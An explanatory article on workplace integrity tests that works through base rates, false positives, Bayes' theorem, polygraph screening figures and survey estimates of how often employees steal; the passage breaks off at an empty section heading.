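# Base rates, false positives and the value of screening job applicants for dishonesty

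## What integrity tests are and how their errors are counted

An integrity test is a written test that employers use to identify job applicants who are likely to steal or misbehave at work. It asks about attitudes, habits and past conduct, and the answers are used to produce a score. The tests originally targeted theft, but most publishers now target a wider range of acts that psychologists call counterproductive work behaviour, including absence, lateness, abuse of sick leave and damage to property. The tests cost little, but many of their results are wrong, which has kept them controversial. Researchers who followed people hired despite a failing score found no theft by most of them.

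An employer wants such a test to produce a better group of hires, which is not the same as a correct verdict on each applicant. In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, the industrial psychologist Paul Sackett bases the case for the tests on whether a workforce chosen with them misbehaves less than one chosen without them. He adds two conditions that matter for the argument over errors. There must be more applicants than openings, so that the employer has to reject some people anyway, and applicants do not learn their scores.

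Employers have other motives too. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, lists the low price of machine-scored tests and the fear of "negligent hiring" lawsuits, in which an injured party sues a firm for hiring a dangerous or incompetent worker. Some firms hoped that a record of testing would help their defence, but no published case had yet tested this.

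The same study estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American business establishments used the tests, mainly for less-skilled jobs such as shop clerk or convenience-store worker. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally prevents employers from using lie detectors on applicants, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). The act greatly increased demand for the written tests, since employers who had relied on the polygraph needed a replacement. There is less evidence on present use. *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, from the US Office of Personnel Management, describes the tests as a common way to screen out candidates from large groups of applicants, but gives no count of users.

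### Overt and personality-based tests

Overt tests ask about dishonesty directly. The Office of Technology Assessment collected typical items, such as "Do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" and "How easy is it to get away with stealing?" According to Sackett, such tests cover the applicant's beliefs about how common theft is and how harshly thieves should be punished, how often the applicant thinks about stealing, the excuses he or she accepts for it, and what he or she admits to having done. One of the oldest is the Reid Report, which John E. Reid developed in 1947. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Integrity Tests* describes it as fifty yes-or-no items whose purpose is plain. Other overt tests use scales of agreement, and some ask for a figure. One item in QIC-WD's *Integrity Tests* asks for the dollar value of the supplies the applicant takes home each month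 beyond what the job requires.

Personality-based tests, also known as veiled-purpose tests, do not mention theft. Applicants answer questions such as "How often do you blush?" or mark statements such as "You are more sensible than adventurous" true or false. Publishers claim that certain traits go together with misconduct. Sackett lists some publishers' names for what their tests measure: "wayward impulse", "organizational delinquency" and "employee deviance", the last of which covers thrill-seeking, hostility and trouble with authority. A publisher can build such a test without a theory of character by trying out many items and keeping only those whose answers correlate with later misconduct.

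Both kinds of test depend on what applicants choose to report about themselves. Applicants can often guess the right answer to an overt question, so the Office of Personnel Management advises caution with the scores. The Office of Technology Assessment noted another problem, which is that applicants who honestly admit to an old theft may fail because of it. Sackett describes a newer form, the conditional reasoning test, which is presented as a test of logic to make faking harder. One item asks why American cars have become more reliable. An applicant can answer that carmakers used to know less, or that they used to build bad cars on purpose to sell spare parts. The second answer is supposed to show that the applicant readily assumes hostile motives. Applicants who work out the purpose can fake this test as well.

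### From score to decision

An applicant fails an integrity test by scoring below a cutoff. Many publishers apply the cutoff for the client and report a verdict such as "recommend" or "not acceptable", sometimes with a few grades of risk in between. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that specialists consider the full range of scores more informative, but that interpreting it properly requires knowing the test's margin of error, which few employers do. A verdict doesn't show that margin, and two applicants whose scores differ by a single point, well within the margin, can receive opposite verdicts.

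The cutoff score varies with the test, the workplace, the client's wishes and the number of applicants. In the research that the Office reviewed, between 30 and 60 percent of test-takers scored below it. Publishers warn employers not to decide on the score alone, but some employers do. *Your Cheating Heart*, an article from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), quotes the personnel director of a Dallas property company that began testing in 2005 and made the test the first step in hiring: "If you fail, you go no further."

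A stricter cutoff fails more of the dishonest applicants but also more of the honest ones, and a looser cutoff passes more of both. Moving the cutoff therefore reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and only a better test can reduce both.

### The four outcomes

Every applicant is either dishonest or honest and either fails or passes the test, which gives four outcomes. The table below shows the counts for an invented example of 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are dishonest. "Flagged" means the applicant failed.

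| | Dishonest | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positives (TP): 80 | False positives (FP): 360 | 440 |
| **Passed** | False negatives (FN): 20 | True negatives (TN): 540 | 560 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 (*N*) |

The usual measures of error are all ratios of these counts. They differ in which group of people stands below the line.

| Measure | In words | In symbols | In the example |
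|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who are dishonest | (TP + FN) / *N* | 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of dishonest applicants whom the test flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of honest applicants whom the test passes | TN / (TN + FP) | 60% |
| False-positive rate | Share of honest applicants whom the test flags | FP / (FP + TN), or 1 − specificity | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged applicants who are dishonest | TP / (TP + FP) | 18% |
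| Selection ratio | Share of all applicants whom the employer hires | Hires / *N* | 56%, if everyone who passes gets a job |

The validity coefficient, *r*, is a different sort of measure. It is the correlation between test scores and the criterion, the later outcome against which researchers check the test, such as dismissal for theft. It runs from 0, for a test that carries no information, to 1, for a test that orders people perfectly. (Strictly it can also be negative; researchers usually arrange the signs so that a useful test comes out positive.) When both the score and the criterion have only two values, as in the table of outcomes, the formula is

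*r* = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(flagged × passed × dishonest × honest).

In the invented example, *r* is about 0.24. This is realistic, since Sackett puts the average correlation in the research at 0.2 to 0.3. Working out the four counts, including how many honest people fail, also requires the base rate and the cutoff, so readers cannot calculate the errors from a study that publishes only its correlation.

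Filling in the table also requires knowing who is dishonest, which nobody knows in practice. Researchers have to use a substitute criterion, and the most common one for theft is detection. A thief who is never caught then counts as honest, so if the test flagged that person, the study records a hit as a false positive. Conversely, a person may have the dishonest disposition that the test indicates but never act on it at work.

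### Two shares that people confuse

The false-positive rate is the share of honest applicants who are flagged. It sounds similar to the share of flagged applicants who are honest, which is 1 minus the positive predictive value. In the example, the test flags 360 honest applicants, who make up 40 percent of the 900 honest applicants and 82 percent of the 440 flagged ones. In probability notation, where the upright bar means "given that", the false-positive rate is P(flagged | honest) and the other share is P(honest | flagged).

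The first share is an honest applicant's risk of failing the test. A manager looking at a failing score needs the second share, which is the chance that the person who failed is honest. The usual mistake is to take the first for the second. A manager told that the false-positive rate is 40 percent may conclude that a person who fails is 60 percent likely to be dishonest, when the true figure in the example is 18 percent. A publisher who quotes 40 percent and a critic who quotes 82 percent can therefore both be right about the same test and the same applicants.

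In one passage, the Office of Technology Assessment wrongly said that the tests correctly identified more than 94 percent of the people they marked as thieves. According to the same study's summary, the figure describes people who *passed* and were not later caught stealing. The study also changes its denominator. It gives errors for theft as a share of those who failed, but errors for broader misconduct as a share of those who behaved well, so comparing the two sets of percentages makes the tests seem far better on misconduct than the data can show. The study also uses the overall misclassification rate, which adds both kinds of error and divides by everyone tested: (FP + FN) / *N*, or 38 percent in the example. This rate treats rejecting an honest applicant and hiring a thief as equally bad.

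### The reversed labels in the Taylor–Russell literature

A second body of work on hiring tests uses the same terms in the opposite sense, because it starts from the good workers. It goes back to Taylor and Russell's *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (1939). Taylor and Russell worked at the Western Electric Company and wanted to know how much a test of modest validity would improve the group of people hired. Their tables use the proportion of present employees whom the firm considers satisfactory, the selection ratio and the validity coefficient to give the proportion of satisfactory people among those selected, now usually called the success ratio.

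Taylor and Russell did not use the term "base rate". Later authors applied it to the first of Taylor and Russell's quantities. In Director, Cascio and Boudreau's *Key Tools for Human Resource Management (Collection)* (2013), for example, it means the proportion of present employees who are satisfactory. A "positive" in this tradition is a person the employer hires. Waller's *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors* (2023), a statistical software manual, defines a false positive as a hired person who is not qualified, and sensitivity as the probability that a qualified person gets the job.

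The teaching slides in the University of Oklahoma's *Personnel Selection* give an example in which a test selects 108 of 250 people and rejects 142. Of those selected, 85 succeed and 23 do not. Of those rejected, 43 would have succeeded. The slides count the 23 bad hires as false positives, but in the debate over integrity tests the term refers to people like the 43, who were rejected but would have succeeded.

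The table below uses both sets of terms to describe the 1,000 applicants from the earlier example, assuming that the employer hires everyone who passes and that "satisfactory" means only "honest".

| Term | When the test looks for dishonest people | In the Taylor–Russell literature |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | An applicant who fails | An applicant who gets the job |
| False positive | An honest applicant who fails (360) | A dishonest applicant who gets the job (20) |
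| False negative | A dishonest applicant who passes (20) | An honest applicant who fails (360) |
| Base rate | Share who are dishonest (10%) | Share who are satisfactory (90%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of dishonest applicants who fail (80%) | Share of satisfactory applicants who get the job (60%) |
| Specificity | Share of honest applicants who pass (60%) | Share of unsatisfactory applicants who fail (80%) |
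| Positive predictive value | Share of those who fail who are dishonest (18%) | Share of hires who are satisfactory (96%) |

The selection ratio and the validity coefficient mean the same thing in both literatures, but the other terms do not. In particular, a "low base rate" means few thieves in one literature and few good workers in the other. In real hiring the two columns are not exact opposites, because an honest cashier may still be slow or rude, and an employer looking for satisfactory workers will count that cashier as a failure.

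## Why most flagged applicants are honest when dishonesty is rare

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are dishonest, a base rate of 5 percent. The employer gives them an integrity test that correctly classifies 80 percent of the dishonest applicants and 80 percent of the honest ones. The test flags 40 of the 50 dishonest applicants and 190 of the 950 honest ones. Only 40 of the 230 flagged applicants, or 17 percent, are dishonest, because honest applicants outnumber dishonest ones by 19 to 1.

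| | Dishonest | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| **Passed** | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 5 percent figure is an assumption, because nobody has a firm count of dishonest applicants. The test has a validity coefficient of 0.31, just above Sackett's average of 0.2 to 0.3, so it is if anything slightly better than real tests.

### The formula in counts

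The 17 percent is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability that converts P(flagged | dishonest) into P(dishonest | flagged). Let *N* be the number of applicants, *b* the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. There are *N* × *b* dishonest applicants, and the test flags a share *s* of them. There are *N* × (1 − *b*) honest applicants, and the test flags a share *f* of them. Everyone who fails belongs to one of these two groups, so the positive predictive value is

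PPV = *N b s* / (*N b s* + *N* (1 − *b*) *f*) = *b s* / (*b s* + (1 − *b*) *f*).

*N* cancels, so the size of the applicant pool doesn't affect the result. With the example's figures, the formula gives 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 0.17.

The term (1 − *b*) *f* represents the honest people who fail. When dishonesty is rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so this term stays near *f* even as dishonesty becomes rarer. The other term, *b s*, shrinks in proportion to the base rate. Halving the base rate from 5 to 2.5 percent therefore cuts the positive predictive value nearly in half, from 17 to 9 percent, even though the test has not changed.

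### The formula in odds

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before the test, the odds that an applicant is dishonest are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. After a failing score, they are the true positives divided by the false positives:

odds after a flag = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*s* / *f*].

The first bracket is the prior odds, which depend only on the applicants. The second is the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the test and measures how many times as often dishonest people fail as honest people do. Here the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 4 gives 4 to 19, and 4 / (4 + 19) is again 17 percent. A failing score more than triples the chance that an applicant is dishonest, but the prior odds are so low that the applicant is still probably honest.

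A pass multiplies the odds that an applicant is dishonest by (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*), which is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter. The odds fall from 1:19 to 1:76, so 1.3 percent of those who pass are dishonest.

The chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the condition is in the group tested, so it can change when an employer takes a test from one group of people to another. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of teaching slides for psychologists, gives the example of a diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 87.5 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. In a clinic where 1 percent of patients have the disorder, a patient with a positive result has an 8 percent chance of having it. In a clinic where 25 percent have it, the chance is 74 percent. The likelihood ratio is 8.75 in both clinics, so the difference comes from the base rate.

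The next table applies the integrity test from the example to 1,000 applicants at four base rates. Its last two columns compare the test with a rule that classifies everyone as honest.

| Base rate | Dishonest people flagged | Honest people flagged | Positive predictive value | Verdicts correct, using the test | Verdicts correct, calling everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% | 80% | 99% |
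| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 80% | 95% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 80% | 50% |

An "80 percent accurate" test is right about 80 percent of the people it flags only in the last row, where half of the people tested are dishonest. That row applies to a researcher who tries out a test on equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, but an employer who then uses the test on ordinary applicants should expect results from much higher in the table, where dishonesty is rarer. *Advancing the assessment of automated deception detection systems* (2019) criticises research on computerised lie detection for leaving out low base rates, which makes the systems seem more accurate and more useful than they are.

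Trained people make this mistake too. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen noticed in the 1950s that their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy. Physicians have similar trouble with a breast-cancer problem that *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* adapts from a study by Eddy. In the problem, 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, and the mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. That false-positive rate is less than half the one in the hiring example, yet a woman with a positive mammogram has only a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree when interpreting test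 results. One of its cases is almost identical to the hiring example. A fracture has a prior probability of 5 percent, and a positive result from a scan with 85 percent sensitivity and 75 percent specificity raises that probability to about 15 percent.

### Meehl and Rosen's comparison with the base rate

The last column of the table comes from an argument about clinical diagnosis in Meehl and Rosen's (1955) *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. A clinician who knows how common a condition is can often be right most of the time without examining anyone, by giving every patient the most common diagnosis. Meehl and Rosen argued that an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than relying on base rates alone would. They added that readers could seldom check this, because published research on tests almost never reported the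 base rate.

When 5 percent of applicants are dishonest, the integrity test is less accurate than assuming everyone is honest. Among 1,000 applicants, that assumption is right for 950. The test is right for 800, of whom about 40 are dishonest and 760 are honest. The gap is larger at a base rate of 1 percent. The two methods are equally accurate at 20 percent, and the test is more accurate at 50 percent.

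When the test is exactly as accurate as calling every applicant honest, its positive predictive value is 50 percent. This is because switching to the test changes the verdict only on the people it flags, correcting an error for each dishonest person and creating one for each honest person. As long as dishonest people are a minority of applicants, the test is therefore more accurate than guessing from the base rate only if most of the people it flags are dishonest.

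Vrieze's slides show the same pattern in figures from a 1998 study by Arbisi and Ben-Porath of the F scale, part of a widely used personality questionnaire called the MMPI. When 45 percent of people had the condition sought, a cutoff of 100 classified 88 percent of them correctly, compared with 55 percent for assuming that nobody had it, which Vrieze calls "betting the base rate". When only 16 percent had the condition, both methods were correct for 84 percent of people, and half of those the cutoff flagged had the condition. In the same group, a cutoff of 90 was correct for only 74 percent, and 38 percent of those it flagged had the condition.

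An employer who calls every applicant honest has in effect stopped screening, because that rule never identifies a dishonest one. If the rule is more accurate than a test that catches 40 of 50 dishonest applicants, that shows a flaw in accuracy as a measure. Accuracy equals *b s* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*), so at a base rate of 5 percent, specificity (1 − *f*) counts for 19 times as much as sensitivity (*s*). A test can therefore be very accurate while missing nearly every dishonest applicant. Accuracy also gives equal weight to flagging an honest applicant and missing a dishonest one, which few employers would do.

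The comparison also assumes that the employer can hire everyone. Suppose there are only 770 jobs for the 1,000 applicants, so the employer must reject 230 people. If the employer picks at random, it will hire about 38 dishonest people and reject about 218 honest ones. If it hires those who pass the test, it will hire 10 dishonest people and reject 190 honest ones. The test does better on both counts, even though 83 percent of the people it flags are honest and it is less accurate than calling everyone honest.

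With 1,000 jobs to fill, each flag would leave a post empty, and the test would be harder to justify. Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel (1993) argued in *Misconceptions in Martin and Terris's (1991) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"*, part of a dispute over false positives in lie detection, that whether a test is worth using then depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. High enough stakes can justify acting on a small probability. In one of Vrieze's examples, patients have a 1 percent risk of suicide. Hospitalizing all of them is better if a suicide is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stay, but not if it is about twice as bad.

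### How few honest people can fail

For a single flagged applicant, the practical question is often whether the flag is more likely right than wrong. That requires more true positives than false positives, *b s* > (1 − *b*) *f*, which rearranges to a limit on the false-positive rate:

*f* < *s* × *b* / (1 − *b*).

In the example, the limit on the false-positive rate is 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 4 percent. The test's actual rate is 20 percent, nearly five times the limit. Detecting more dishonest applicants would hardly help, because even a test that caught all of them would have to fail no more than about 5 percent of honest people.

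Murphy's *Detecting Infrequent Deception* (1987) used similar reasoning against proposals to screen people routinely with the polygraph and similar devices. He showed that the base rate and the share of truthful people who fail are enough to set limits on the use of any test of deception, and called these limits "extremely restrictive" when the base rate is below 10 percent. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the highest tolerable false-positive rate is 8.9 percent when one person in ten is deceptive, 0.8 percent when one in 100 is, and 0.08 percent when one in 1,000 is. Murphy concluded that the long debate over the accuracy of lie detectors was irrelevant to such screening, because it required far more accuracy than even their most enthusiastic supporters claimed.

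If a test is equally accurate with honest and dishonest people, most of the applicants it flags will be dishonest only if its accuracy is higher than one minus the base rate. That means over 95 percent at a base rate of 5 percent, and over 99 percent at a base rate of 1 percent. A test just above that threshold would still be wrong about nearly half of the applicants it flags. For nine out of ten flagged applicants to be dishonest at the 5 percent base rate, the test would need to be right about 99.4 percent of the time with each group.

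In the research that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed, 30 to 60 percent of the people who took employers' integrity tests failed. If 30 percent of 1,000 applicants fail and only 50 applicants are dishonest, then at most 50 of the 300 who fail, or 17 percent, are dishonest, even if the test catches every dishonest applicant. If 60 percent fail, the limit is 8 percent. The positive predictive value, which is the share of failing applicants who are dishonest, can never exceed the base rate divided by the share of applicants who fail, however good the questions are. The only ways to raise this limit are to test a group with a higher proportion of dishonest people or to flag fewer people.

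### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Flagging fewer people means missing more of the dishonest ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review focused on security screening, calculated how severe this trade-off becomes when the people sought are very rare. It assumed 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than the evidence gave reason to expect from a polygraph. The index is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen spy looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen loyal employee, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

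The Council then set the threshold for failing at two different levels. The table shows the Council's counts and percentages calculated from them.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
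| Share of all verdicts that are correct | 84.0% | 99.5% |

With the lenient definition of failure, investigators must find 8 spies among 1,606 suspects. The strict definition leaves only 41 suspects, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and keep their clearances. Failing under the strict definition is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 51 instead of about 5. But the prior odds of being a spy are 1 to 999, so a person who fails is still about 20 times as likely to be loyal as to be a spy.

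The procedure classifies 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but it misses four out of five spies. An agency would classify 99.9 percent of employees correctly if it declared all 10,000 loyal.

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that polygraph programmes might deter some violations and prompt admissions, because those effects depend on what employees believe about the machine. But it also warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax their other precautions.

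An appendix to the same review, *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, shows how much a more accurate test would help by giving the number of false positives for each true positive. The results below compare a good test with a mediocre one when the threshold is set to catch 80 percent of the people sought.

| Base rate | Accuracy index 0.90 | Accuracy index 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 634 |
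| 1 in 100 | 21 | 63 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

Raising the accuracy index from 0.70 to 0.90, a very large improvement for any psychological test, cuts the number of false alarms per person caught to about a third. Testing a group in which the behaviour is ten times as common cuts it to about a tenth. Better accuracy helps more when the threshold is stricter. If the test needs to catch only 20 percent of spies, and 1 in 1,000 people tested is a spy, the same improvement cuts the false alarms from 240 to 20 for each spy caught. According to the appendix, all these ratios get worse if deceptive people learn to manipulate the test.

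### Adding a second test

Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests. According to the National Research Council, they screen for very rare conditions only occasionally, and when they do, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a better follow-up test exists for those who screen positive. Retesting only the people who fail is attractive because a much larger share of them are dishonest than in the original pool.

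In the hiring example, 230 people fail the test, and 40 of them are dishonest. The employer could give these 230 a second test, also 80 percent right about each group, and reject only those who fail again. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test flags 32 of the 40 dishonest people (80 percent) and 38 of the 190 honest people (20 percent). Of the 70 who fail both tests, 46 percent are dishonest. The second failure, like the first, multiplies the odds that a person is dishonest by 4, raising them from 4:19 to 16:19.

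The second test reduces the number of honest people rejected from 190 to 38, but it also clears 8 of the dishonest applicants whom the first test caught. Together with the 10 who passed the first test, 18 of the 50 dishonest applicants now go undetected, so the sensitivity of the whole procedure is 64 percent. A third independent test would raise the positive predictive value to 77 percent and let about 24 of the 50 through. An employer who instead rejected anyone who failed either of two tests would miss only 2 dishonest applicants but would reject 342 honest ones.

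All these gains depend on the tests being independent. This means that honest people who failed the first test are no more likely than other honest people to fail the second, and the same holds among dishonest people. Vrieze describes evidence that is both independent and valid as ideal and rare. *Application of Bayes' Theorem in Valuating Depression Tests Performance* notes that when clinicians combine several imperfect tests, the results are generally correlated even among people with the same true condition.

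Different integrity tests may misjudge the same applicants because they all rely on self-report. An honest applicant who fails one test by admitting to an old theft will probably make the same admission on the next, and a dishonest one who can guess the desired answers will probably guess them on both.

Suppose an honest person who failed the first test has a 50 percent chance of failing the second, instead of 20 percent, and a dishonest person who failed the first has a 90 percent chance, instead of 80. The second test can still be right about 80 percent of each group overall. Of the 230 people retested, 36 dishonest and 95 honest ones now fail again, so the positive predictive value is 27 percent instead of 46. It is lower because the likelihood ratio of the second test, among people who have already failed the first, has dropped from 4 to 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Fewer dishonest applicants go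 undetected, 14 instead of 18, because the second test also repeats more of the first one's correct results. If the second test always repeated the first one's result, the ratio would be 1 and the positive predictive value would stay at 17 percent.

A follow-up therefore helps most when it uses a different kind of information, for example from an investigation of what the person has done. The National Research Council thought there were good theoretical reasons to expect that combining methods would improve the detection of deception, but it found no serious research on such combinations. It also found no follow-up test for the polygraph comparable to the follow-up tests used in medicine. It advised agencies that kept the polygraph to treat a failing result only as a reason for detailed investigation, and never as grounds in itself for action against an employee.

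## How common theft and misconduct are among workers

The 5 percent base rate in the hiring example was assumed. Published estimates of the share of workers who steal range from about 2 percent to more than 50 percent. They differ mostly because researchers define theft differently, cover different lengths of time, and rely on either employers' records or workers' own answers.

### Theft that employers detect

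The lowest figures come from employers' records. The Office of Technology Assessment found five studies in which grocery firms, department stores and a convenience-store chain gave people an integrity test, hired them regardless of their score, and later counted those caught stealing. The share caught ranged from 2.4 percent in the largest study (3,790 people) to 9.8 percent in the smallest (61 people). Together, the employers caught 168 of 5,658 people, or 3.0 percent.

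Even these five studies counted different things. One counted only people "caught stealing", while another included anyone dismissed for theft "or some related offense". The smallest study, which has the highest rate, also counted employees disciplined for mishandling cash or goods, some of whom may have been careless rather than dishonest. Any such figure also depends on how hard the employer looks. A shop that checks its tills every night will catch more thieves than one that checks them monthly, even if the staff behave identically.

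### What workers admit anonymously

Workers admit to far more theft than employers detect. The sociologists John Clark and Richard Hollinger surveyed employees of 16 retail chains, 21 general hospitals and 10 electronics manufacturers, and summarised the results for the National Institute of Justice in 1983. They mailed a random sample of staff at each organisation an anonymous questionnaire about how often they had committed particular acts against their current employer in the past year. They received 9,175 replies.

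The table gives the main acts against property. The last column adds up the survey's three highest frequency bands.

| Act in the past year | At least once | At least four times |
|---|---|---|
| **Retail (3,567 replies)** | | |
| Misused the staff discount | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Took store merchandise | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Took or borrowed money without approval | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Any of seven acts | 35.1% | |
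| **Hospitals (4,111 replies)** | | |
| Took supplies such as linen | 27.3% | 9.4% |
| Took or used patients' medication | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Took equipment or tools | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Any of five acts | 33.3% | |
| **Manufacturing (1,497 replies)** | | |
| Took raw materials | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| Took tools or equipment | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| Took finished products | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Any of six acts | 28.4% | |

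People who cite this survey usually say that about a third of employees steal. In retail, that third consists largely of people who misused a discount, for example by buying goods for a friend at the staff price. Without the discount item, the retail figure would fall to between 6.6 and 21.7 percent, depending on how many people admitted to more than one of the other six acts. Only 0.7 percent of retail employees said they took merchandise once a week or more.

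A wider definition of misconduct raises the rate. Clark and Hollinger also asked about "production deviance", which covers long lunches, lateness, false sick days, sloppy work, and working under the influence of alcohol or drugs. In retail, 65 percent of employees reported at least one of these, compared with 69 percent in hospitals and 82 percent in manufacturing. Long lunches and breaks were the most common in every sector. Many integrity tests now target this broader kind of misconduct, and by this definition most workers are guilty of it.

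Clark and Hollinger considered their theft figures conservative, since some respondents will have concealed their thefts. Only 54 percent of the sample replied, although the researchers estimated the response rate at 65 to 70 percent after excluding people who had already left their jobs. Nobody knows whether those who did not reply stole more than those who did.

How misconduct is defined can affect its measured rate more than the period a survey covers. Security Magazine reported on a survey by Voorhees and colleagues of nearly 800 service employees and customers about "sweethearting", or giving customers unauthorised free or discounted goods and services. About 67 percent of respondents had taken part in the previous two months. That is almost twice the retail figure in Clark and Hollinger's survey, which covered a whole year.

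### Questions that protect the person who answers

Even an anonymous form requires people to put a confession on paper. Survey researchers have developed techniques for estimating how many people in a group have done something without learning whether any one of them has.

In the randomized response technique, chance decides whether a person answers the question truthfully. One version works as follows:

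1. Each respondent rolls a die in private.
2. Anyone who rolls a one must answer "yes", and anyone who rolls a six must answer "no", whatever the truth.
3. Everyone else truthfully answers the question "Have you stolen from your employer?"
4. The researcher sees only the answers and subtracts the "yes" answers that the die should have produced.

Suppose that 600 people take part and 220 say "yes". About 100 of them will have rolled a one. About 400 people will have rolled a number from two to five, and they must account for the remaining 120 "yes" answers, so the estimated theft rate is 120 / 400, or 30 percent. In symbols, if λ is the share who say "yes" and π is the share who have stolen,

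λ = 1/6 + (4/6) π, so π = (λ − 1/6) / (4/6).

About 70 of the 220 people who said "yes" have stolen nothing, so a "yes" does not prove that the person who gave it has stolen. At this theft rate, the technique needs about two and a half times as many respondents as a direct question for the same margin of error.

The estimate also depends on people following the rule for their die roll. An honest employee who rolls a one may say "no" because "yes" sounds like a confession. If all 70 such employees in the example did this, only 150 people would say "yes", and the estimate would fall from 30 to 12.5 percent.

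Researchers can test whether randomized response works by questioning people whose guilt is already known. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, did this with people identified as having committed social security fraud, using interviewers who did not know the respondents had been caught. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, combined six validation studies of individuals with 32 studies that compared methods of questioning. They concluded that randomized response gives more valid data than conventional questions.

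In the unmatched count technique, the researcher divides respondents at random into two groups. One group gets a list of mildly embarrassing acts, such as illegal parking, and the other gets the same list with theft added. Respondents report only how many acts they have done, not which ones. Because the groups are random, the acts on the short list should be equally common in both, and any difference between the average counts should come from theft. In an example from myHRfuture's *Can you measure employee fraud?*, the averages are 2.35 acts for the short list and 2.72 for the long one. The difference is 0.37, so an estimated 37 percent of respondents have committed employee fraud.

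A person whose count shows that he has done everything on the list, or nothing, reveals his answer about every act, so the researcher has to choose the other acts carefully. The estimate is also imprecise because each group's average varies by chance. If the counts had a standard deviation of 1 and each group had 100 people, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way.

### Wimbush and Dalton's estimate

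*Base-Rate for Employee Theft* (Wimbush and Dalton, 1997) applied both techniques to employees with access to cash, supplies, merchandise or products that are easy to turn into cash. Both produced theft rates above 50 percent, depending on how much theft one considers trivial.

Greater candour may explain part of the gap between this result and Clark and Hollinger's figure of one third, but the two studies also questioned different people. Wimbush and Dalton looked only at employees who had access to things worth stealing, whereas Clark and Hollinger sampled staff at all levels. In Clark and Hollinger's survey, the occupations with the freest access to valuable property reported the most theft. These were sales clerks in shops, engineers in factories, and nurses and technicians in hospitals.

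The agreement between the two techniques is somewhat reassuring, because a reluctance to say "yes" affects only randomized response. Careless answering, however, pushes both estimates towards 50 percent. In the die version described above, people who answer at random say "yes" half the time, which the formula converts to a theft rate of 50 percent. In an unmatched count, people who pick a number at random average half an act more on the longer list, which also implies a rate of 50 percent. Carelessness could therefore raise an estimate towards 50 percent when the true rate is 30, but it could not by itself push the estimate above 50.

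The techniques have been less informative about individual kinds of misconduct. *Base Rates of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Atamanik-Dunphy, 2009) used randomized response to ask students and a national sample about 66 behaviours. Only 15 produced statistically significant results among the students, and 7 in the national sample.

### Figures from the security industry

Companies that sell protection against theft have an interest in high figures. The technology firm Verensics announced in April 2026 that its survey platform had produced 50.4 disclosures for every 100 employees, about 30 times the rate of traditional whistleblower hotlines. The data came from 8,721 workers at 133 retail sites (Verensics, *report finds 30x intelligence gap between employee disclosures and traditional hotline benchmarks*, 2026). One worker can make several disclosures, and a disclosure can be about a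 colleague's theft, so the figure does not show that half of retail workers steal. The sites also had high "shrink", so they do not represent retail as a whole.

Shrink, or shrinkage, is the value of stock that is missing after a shop accounts for sales and unsold goods. It is a poor guide to the base rate because it includes shoplifting and clerical errors as well as employee theft. Inventory experts admitted privately to Clark and Hollinger that separating these causes was virtually impossible. Even an exact dollar figure for employee theft would not show how many employees stole, because the same loss could come from a few people or many.

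### Why applicants may differ from employees

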